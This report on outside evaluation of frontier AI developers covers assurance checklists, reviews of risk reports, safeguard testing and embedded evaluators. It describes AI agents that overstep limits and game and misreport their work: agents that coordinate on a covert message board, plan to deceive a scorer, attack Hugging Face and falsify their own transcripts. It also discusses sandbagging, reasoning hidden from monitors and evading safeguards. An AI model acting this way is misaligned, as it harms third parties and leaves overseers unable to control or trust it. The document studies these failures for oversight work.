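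Knowing what went wrong during training can help evaluators decide what to test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of Claude Opus 4. METR asked what Anthropic had observed and how it had dealt with the problem. If the finished model no longer shows the persona, the repair may have worked, or the model may show it only in rarer situations. An evaluator who had never heard of the persona would have no particular reason to check which is true.

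Technical faults can also invalidate a test. On 12 November 2025, METR learned that the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might have had a bug that affected its results. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

### The checklist for GPT-5

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 and wanted to know whether the real figure could be much higher. It had good reason to doubt the model's scores, because Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that the model would sometimes sandbag to avoid losing capabilities.

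In August 2025, it therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. The answers covered the capabilities OpenAI expected, the pressures the model had faced in training, the best ways to elicit its abilities, and the tools and other resources available to it. The published GPT-5 report omits some of the details, but METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. These are the ones that bear most on the test results:

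| OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Why METR needed it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Otherwise a low score might reflect the suppression, and further training might undo it |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Otherwise innocent reasoning would be weak evidence against sandbagging |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend in effective compute | A score well below the trend would suggest that the test had missed something |
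| OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Otherwise OpenAI's staff might get far more out of the model than METR could |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | The company had run many tests that METR had not seen |

METR concluded that, barring a dramatic break in the trend, further incremental development of GPT-5 was very unlikely to let AI speed up AI research more than tenfold or let models survive and resist shutdown on their own. GPT-5's measured ability was too low for either danger, and OpenAI's answers to METR's questions made METR more confident in that measurement and in its check for sandbagging.

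The answers also helped METR estimate what OpenAI might have by April 2026. METR assumed that OpenAI could have had a model as good as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about 60 days before its release. It calculated a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes, and set 20 hours as a conservative limit. Confidential information from OpenAI made METR more confident in that limit. Outsiders could not have estimated the 60 days by testing the model, because tests don't show how long a company has had an equally good one.

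METR assumed that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true and did not verify them. Some of the answers, such as "no known evidence" against a result, could be true whether the company searched thoroughly or not at all. A better question would be what the company did to look for such evidence.

### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR a draft on 20 August 2025, about three months after releasing Opus 4.

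Part of the argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people already knew well. To support this, Anthropic gave METR its estimate of the increase in effective compute. At first it said little about the method. Later it explained how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms, and told METR whether Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark matched what Anthropic would have predicted from early in reinforcement learning. METR could not directly check the estimate, but it could consider whether the method made sense.

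The estimate remains secret, but at METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had shared one. METR thought withholding the figure was appropriate, and said that the figure and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

METR also gave Anthropic a checklist, and published the questions but not the answers. One question was whether the model had received negative rewards for reasoning about scheming, deception or similar misbehaviour. Another was whether it did unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. METR's Beth Barnes explained the concern behind the second question to 80,000 Hours. If evaluators can read the whole chain of thought, she said, the most thinking a model can do unseen is a single pass through its network.

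Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. The first answer apparently resulted from a miscommunication among its staff. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later described, in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with such pressures in three of its models.

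The correction weakened one of Anthropic's main arguments. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a deceptive motive would probably have shown up somewhere. METR replied that leaving a bad motive out of the reasoning might not be a complex task, especially for a model whose training had discouraged it from writing such things down. For the same reason, METR thought the model might recognise tests without saying so.

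Anthropic and METR also disagreed about evidence on the effects of training rewards. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 not to cheat on tasks, but it could penalise only the cheating it caught, which might have taught the model to cheat more carefully. Anthropic argued that this hadn't happened because caught cheating and written mentions of cheating had declined at the same rate. It would have expected the mentions to fall faster if the model had been learning to conceal its behaviour. METR was not convinced, because it isn't obvious what rates to expect in either case. Testing the finished model would not have settled the question, because the model would rarely be caught cheating either way.

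METR still agreed that the risk was low, based on Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. Its disagreements only slightly reduced its confidence. This judgement is reasonable for a model that often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, but the same mistake about a much more capable model would be harder to dismiss.

### How each kind of evidence can go wrong

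Written answers are the easiest evidence to get wrong, even when everyone is honest. The person who fills in a checklist may not have worked on the relevant part of the training, as with Anthropic's first answer about the chain of thought. A company that wants to mislead can also choose its words carefully, for example by writing "no direct pressure", which leaves open the possibility of indirect pressure. But written answers put the company on record and give others something to check. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

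METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had completed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five employees knew about a problem, one interview with a random employee would miss it 80% of the time, and ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time. The real chance of missing a problem is probably higher, because volunteers are not a random sample and people may be reluctant to contradict their employer.

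Documents written before the evaluators asked are harder to slant, because their authors were writing for colleagues. Anthropic gave METR a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. But the company chooses which documents to hand over, and a document can contain the same mistake as the checklist if both came from the same misinformed person.

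Direct inspection depends least on what people remember or are willing to say. With the training code and the records of rewards, evaluators could look for every scoring rule that used the chain of thought. That would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake even without a lucky follow-up question. But evaluators can still inspect the wrong training run, overlook an indirect effect, or run out of time in a very large codebase. UA.News reports that Apollo will see rewards and available reasoning from training runs under its pilot with OpenAI, although OpenAI can withhold some information.

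These kinds of evidence are most useful when evaluators can check one against another. In its pilot, Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a useful remark based only on an employee's word, but it also forces OpenAI to either stand behind the claim or decline publicly.

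### Before and after release

Evaluators need to learn about a training problem while it is still practical for the company to retrain the model before release. METR sent its checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the second day of testing and received answers to the most critical questions five days later, four days before it sent its preliminary report. Since the questions hardly change from one model to the next, a company could prepare most of the answers before testing begins. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. Each answer would still need checking against the new model, because training methods can change.

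After release, the company can't easily undo the training, but it can restrict the model's most sensitive uses and rely less on a monitor that reads its reasoning. Disclosure at that point may still come early enough to change how the company trains its next model. METR had recommended that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models.

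Some secrets should also become less valuable with time. Rivals can learn roughly how good a released model is by testing it, and a figure for how much larger it was than its predecessor soon describes an old product. A training method may stay valuable for much longer because the company may still be using it. In October 2025, five months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic was still withholding details of how it trained its models and filtered their data. METR agreed that publishing these details would plausibly help competitors. A fixed delay before publication would therefore suit figures about scale better than descriptions of methods.

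Whether a company penalised a model's chain of thought during training matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the model's reasoning, but a yes or no answer would give a rival little help in building a better model. OpenAI allowed METR to publish a summary of OpenAI's answer around the time it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. There seems to be no good reason for other companies to delay doing the same.

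### Confidential review and publication

Companies publish fairly general accounts of training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 explains that the model learned through reinforcement learning to think before it answers, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes the training in nearly the same words. Neither description would help an evaluator tell the two models apart. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on openness, gave OpenAI a score of zero for its disclosure of how it acquires training data in the *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

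METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) lists areas in which companies could be more open, with specific technical questions that a developer could answer. The checklist METR gave Anthropic two months later shows that such questions can be made public without revealing secrets, even when the answers must stay private.

Confidential review allows reviewers to see sensitive details and ask follow-up questions. One such question exposed the mistake about Opus 4. In a later review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public could not, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. But readers have to trust a small group of reviewers, who may overlook something. Publication lets anyone look for errors, including rivals with the skill and motive to find them.

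OpenAI tried publication in November 2026, when it released figures on how well its models predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets. The figures come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

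−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports results on part of the company's code that had been kept out of training, because a model could otherwise do well by remembering the text. The last column below gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as in the formula.

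| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a perplexity limit that none of them would cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. He acknowledged the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

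Evaluators can use perplexity figures in a similar way to the effective-compute estimate that Anthropic gave METR in confidence. A sharp fall in perplexity is a warning that a new model may be able to do things that existing tests don't cover. Perplexity is also useful because it measures the result of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power.

However, perplexity misses much of the progress in models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an article on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of it. Mowshowitz also questions how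 much of the leap in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

Comparing scores between companies is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both score 0.8, but the first model's tokens average four bytes of text and the second's average three. Dividing each score by the natural logarithm of 2 and by the average number of bytes per token gives about 0.29 bits per byte for the first model and 0.38 for the second, so the first predicts the text considerably better. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, using the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

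Microsoft's comparison and the criticisms of the graph came within days of publication, and a confidential review would have produced neither. But the figures don't show what OpenAI rewarded, whether it trained on the chain of thought, or what went wrong. Companies could publish short answers to the first two questions with little downside. Evaluators would still need confidential access to check those answers and study the failures in detail.

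## Information about safeguards and about the developer's own tests

A company can argue that its model is safe because the model can't do serious harm, or because safeguards stop people from using it to do harm. Testers need a version without safeguards to check the first claim, and the version released to customers to check the second.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want companies to report both results, because each combination calls for a different response:

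| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to sell, and even to publish the weights |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | May be safe to sell if the company protects the weights and keeps attackers from getting round the safeguards |
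| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Tests of a model's capabilities and tests of its safeguards can both understate the danger. Testers may fail to discover everything the model can do, and attackers may find a way past the safeguards that no tester tried.

One objection is that a single good result should be enough. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon even with its safeguards off, its refusal rate hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals now shows whether the safeguards would protect a later, more capable model. That is a good reason for a company to run the test, but a weak reason to withhold the current model. A good refusal rate alone is less reassuring than a good result with the safeguards off, because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

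Bowen and colleagues tried their approach on four models from 2024. They had no versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then asked the models 39 open-ended questions that resembled real requests for dangerous help. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. OpenAI therefore needed to strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards, while for o1 it could concentrate on securing the weights.

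Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55% and 45%, and complied about as rarely as o1. If the threshold for dangerous ability is 60%, those two might be safe even as open-weight models. If it is 80%, none of the four models has a dangerous ability. A company should therefore set the threshold before it sees the scores.

A low compliance rate can also be misleading, because a customer can ask again. If a model complies 13% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 75% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but a persistent customer will still be more likely to get an answer than the rate for a single attempt suggests.

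### How much companies disclose

Of the companies Bowen and colleagues examined, only OpenAI compared a model with and without safeguards in detail, in its system card for o1. Anthropic ran its weapons tests on a "low-refusal" version of Claude, but did not define the term or give results with safeguards on. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, and wrote that refusals had become more frequent but did not give a rate. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. Outside evaluators also mostly tested models with safeguards on.

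Access has improved since then. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals or filters, and CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Claude Fable 5. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and described the model's abilities separately from the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But published results can still be one-sided. For example, the UK institute's figure for how often GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software comes from tests with the filters off, so it doesn't show how much the filters protect.

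Where full results are too sensitive to publish, Bowen and colleagues would accept a statement of whether the model crossed a given threshold. Readers can compare such statements over time only if the threshold stays the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold had covered models that significantly help attackers but now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but someone who reads that a model is below the new threshold can't tell whether it would have crossed the old one.

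Bowen and colleagues also suggest that companies give their full methods and results to a government institute, which would publish a summary. The institute could then check a model against both thresholds.

### What an outsider needs to judge a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people exploit them. The danger varies from one detail to another:

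| What a reviewer needs to know | Why it matters | Would publishing it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms the safeguard should prevent | A reviewer can't otherwise tell a failure from something outside its purpose | Hardly |
| Where it runs, and who can switch it off | It may work well in one product and be missing from another | Yes, while a gap remains open |
| How often it misses dangerous requests and blocks harmless ones | A filter tested only on easy cases can look very good | The overall rates, a little; the requests that got through, a lot |
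| What sets off an alarm | A small change in the setting can let much more through | Yes |
| What staff do after an alarm | An alarm is of little use if nobody acts on it | The general procedure, a little |

Companies could therefore publish the purpose of a safeguard and its overall error rates, and show the rest to reviewers in confidence.

An outsider who tests a filter thoroughly on the public product can still miss other places where the filter doesn't run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges there. A setting intended for Anthropic's own staff had turned off both the blocking and the logging, according to the Russian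 account, and Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use. This is reassuring only if the search missed few dangerous conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 was dangerous. Up to about 133,000 of the 133 million conversations could still be dangerous. Reviewers would probably learn more by adding known dangerous examples and counting how many the search found.

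Investigators had to use the raw transcripts because the logs were missing. METR's *Updates* recommends that companies treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security, because the systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic's case adds a more ordinary reason, since one wrong setting also hid evidence.

### Reviewing the developer's own evidence

Outsiders can also review tests that the company has already run. This is less demanding than new testing, because reviewers can often work from documents and answers to their questions, without using a dangerous version of the model.

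The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of review that don't involve rerunning the tests. In a methodology review, outsiders check whether a test measures what it should. For example, a biology test may measure general knowledge of microbes when the company wants to know whether the model can help make a weapon. In a holistic review, they check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion for errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

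Both kinds of review are limited because documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks testing internal monitoring at Anthropic and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, where a Redwood Research employee joined them. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

METR reviewed OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and made recommendations about the experiments the company ran under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, METR published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the decision to publish the weights depends heavily on how well the company has estimated what the model can do without those safeguards.

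METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more often. Its first review after the 2025 pilot covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company or its customers. METR received an unredacted version and reviewed both the original text of 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). It also drew on its own measurements of the model, including preliminary results from unreleased tests, so it didn't depend entirely on Anthropic's evidence.

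In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research and development in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw additional non-public material and agreed with the conclusion, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

Much of the disagreement was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's framing, coarse questions and small sample, which could easily miss a minority view. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major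 field. In an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That section of the August report covers the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

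The section's argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. With only the report, a reviewer can judge whether the claims support a rating of "low". To check whether the safeguards work as described, the reviewer would need to test them or see records of how they performed.

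METR had much deeper access for its 5 November review of the section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR could say that Anthropic had not proved its case. With the internal data, it could also question whether the company was right about its own position. This disagreement matters even though the risk was low, because an early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

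McCandlish said that Anthropic "redacted a lot" because details of what was speeding up its research were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping those details secret, but it would hardly apply to METR's opinion on the threshold, which gives rivals little help and which Anthropic let METR publish.

SecureBio's pilot review of an Anthropic risk report describes a similar arrangement for biological risks. A reviewer would get all the non-public data behind the company's judgement and answers to follow-up questions, and would publish conclusions about the risk. Such access is valuable when much of the evidence is expert opinion. When Anthropic assessed whether its later model Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise needed for novel weapons, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. A summary of three opinions may omit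 an important disagreement that a reviewer would see in the experts' notes.

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the August report with access to internal documents. Mythos 5 was not independent, because the report assessed it along with other models. Even so, according to the Russian account, its review described the document as mostly candid but one section as too reassuring, and noted that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it in the report, so readers at least know that an incident is missing.

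### Before release and afterwards

A review before release gives the company time to improve its tests or fix a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum considers methodology reviews most valuable early, while the company can still change the design of its tests. Review before release matters most for open-weight models, which the company can't recall.

Later reviews can draw on more evidence. METR published its May review three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and what METR learned in those months helped persuade it that the risk was very low. If the evidence had shown a higher risk, customers would already have been using the model for three months when METR reported it.

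After release, reviewers can also study how people misuse the model. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found misuse by spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups, among others, according to WDBO. Some users also sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* mentions work at a military institution on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. It was unclear whether anyone meant to use the results as a weapon. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who had overseen a review of US biosecurity preparedness, read Anthropic's report before publication. She said it provided real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI.

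A company's reports of misuse include only the misuse it noticed. Nine detected attempts probably mean about ten in total if the company's monitoring catches 90% of attempts, but about 30 if it catches 30%. Reviewers therefore need to know how often the monitoring misses an attempt, as well as what it caught.

A company could arrange both kinds of review for the same model. METR's October review required only a document, so a company could commission a similar review in the weeks before a launch. Reviewers could return a few months later to examine real misuse and check whether the safeguards had worked as the company expected.

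## Evaluators who work inside the company

An outside reviewer of a risk report sees the evidence the company thought to provide. An embedded evaluator, who works on the company's premises or systems, can ask an engineer why a figure looks odd, request the records behind it and run another experiment the same day.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. OpenAI then invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research to its premises. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym.

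Each task asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal system, and some worked out how to leave messages in it.

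About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they could calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days working on ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to try to find out how the scorer worked.

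Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testing tied to a release would therefore have missed the research model.

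### What the return visits added

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts. Late on the last day of the first visit, it also gave them the full set of 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of larger files. In the draft they sent OpenAI, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

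On the second visit they sampled messages and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the writer of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

On the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had picked with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. That is good coverage, but with a sample of 100, the true share of unmatched messages could still be nearly 5%, and the sample could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere.

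The fuller data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications. The ones the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. If the work had ended after two days, the public report would have relied on these transcripts without warning that agents could tamper with them.

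The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said the models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. One noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from one another so readily. The investigators could not have learned either fact from transcripts covering one week in July, but the agreed scope of the investigation prevented them from following up.

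OpenAI could have provided some of the same benefit by sending data over a secure connection, but the investigators worked out what to request by studying incomplete data and asking staff how they had assembled it. They sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets after the first visit and another after the second. An outsider who received a single package of files would have had to know in advance what to request. OpenAI would presumably also be less willing to let its models' unedited reasoning leave its premises.

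### What the investigators could not settle

OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI suggested one question, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security damage went, or how the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

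The investigation's scope also left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The investigation provides little evidence for or against that claim.

The material was far too long for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and Sol produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

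Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents sometimes performed badly. One overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described how an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a third agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no clear case of Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught one.

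Some findings depend more than others on Sol's judgement. Anyone with the data can recount the agents on the board with a text search. The agents' motives are less certain, because Sol classified 97 of 100 attackers as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans is weaker still, because the search may have missed cases. However, the investigators could not have covered this much material in six days without AI, and their doubts are mostly about why the attack happened, not whether it happened or how large it was.

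OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

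### METR's July proposal

METR's list of posts dates its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, to 28 July, the day before METR agreed terms with OpenAI. Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face investigation closely resemble questions in the proposal. But the investigation left out three important ones: whether similar incidents had happened before, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

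These questions require much deeper access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Investigators would also interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. METR suggests that they could go further by retraining a model without specific parts of the training data to see whether it behaves differently. This would provide the best evidence about causes, but retraining is probably practical only on a small scale.

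METR accepts that a narrower investigation can come first, to give the public basic facts quickly. The six days at OpenAI fit that description. A second stage would require the company to keep the misbehaving model in a usable form. Deactivating the model is a sensible precaution, but investigators could perhaps still run an isolated copy under close supervision.

### The September pledges

In an essay dated 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting in embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Boise State Public Radio quotes him promising "employee-like access" to internal systems. His pledge came after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field.

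Neither pledge settled what evaluators could publish, and both companies sought significant control over this in the negotiations that followed.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted information.

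METR has the third and highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the third also get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

For the public, the step from the first tier to the second may matter most. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If it concluded that the chapter badly understated the danger, Anthropic could stop it from saying so. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. That may be a reasonable way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to upset the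 company.

Most of the exclusions do little to limit METR's evaluation. METR doesn't need customers' private data to judge whether Anthropic's agents could escape control, unless an incident involved a customer. The lack of access to the architecture is more serious, because architecture affects how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, which METR had asked Anthropic about in 2025. Anthropic can answer in writing without showing METR the design, but METR then has to trust the answer.

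### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a particular project. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are best known. It draws on Reuters for Anthropic, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for the Transluce pilot, and thezvi, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio for the Apollo pilot.

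| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Models and records | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety case documents |
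| Held back | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request for it |
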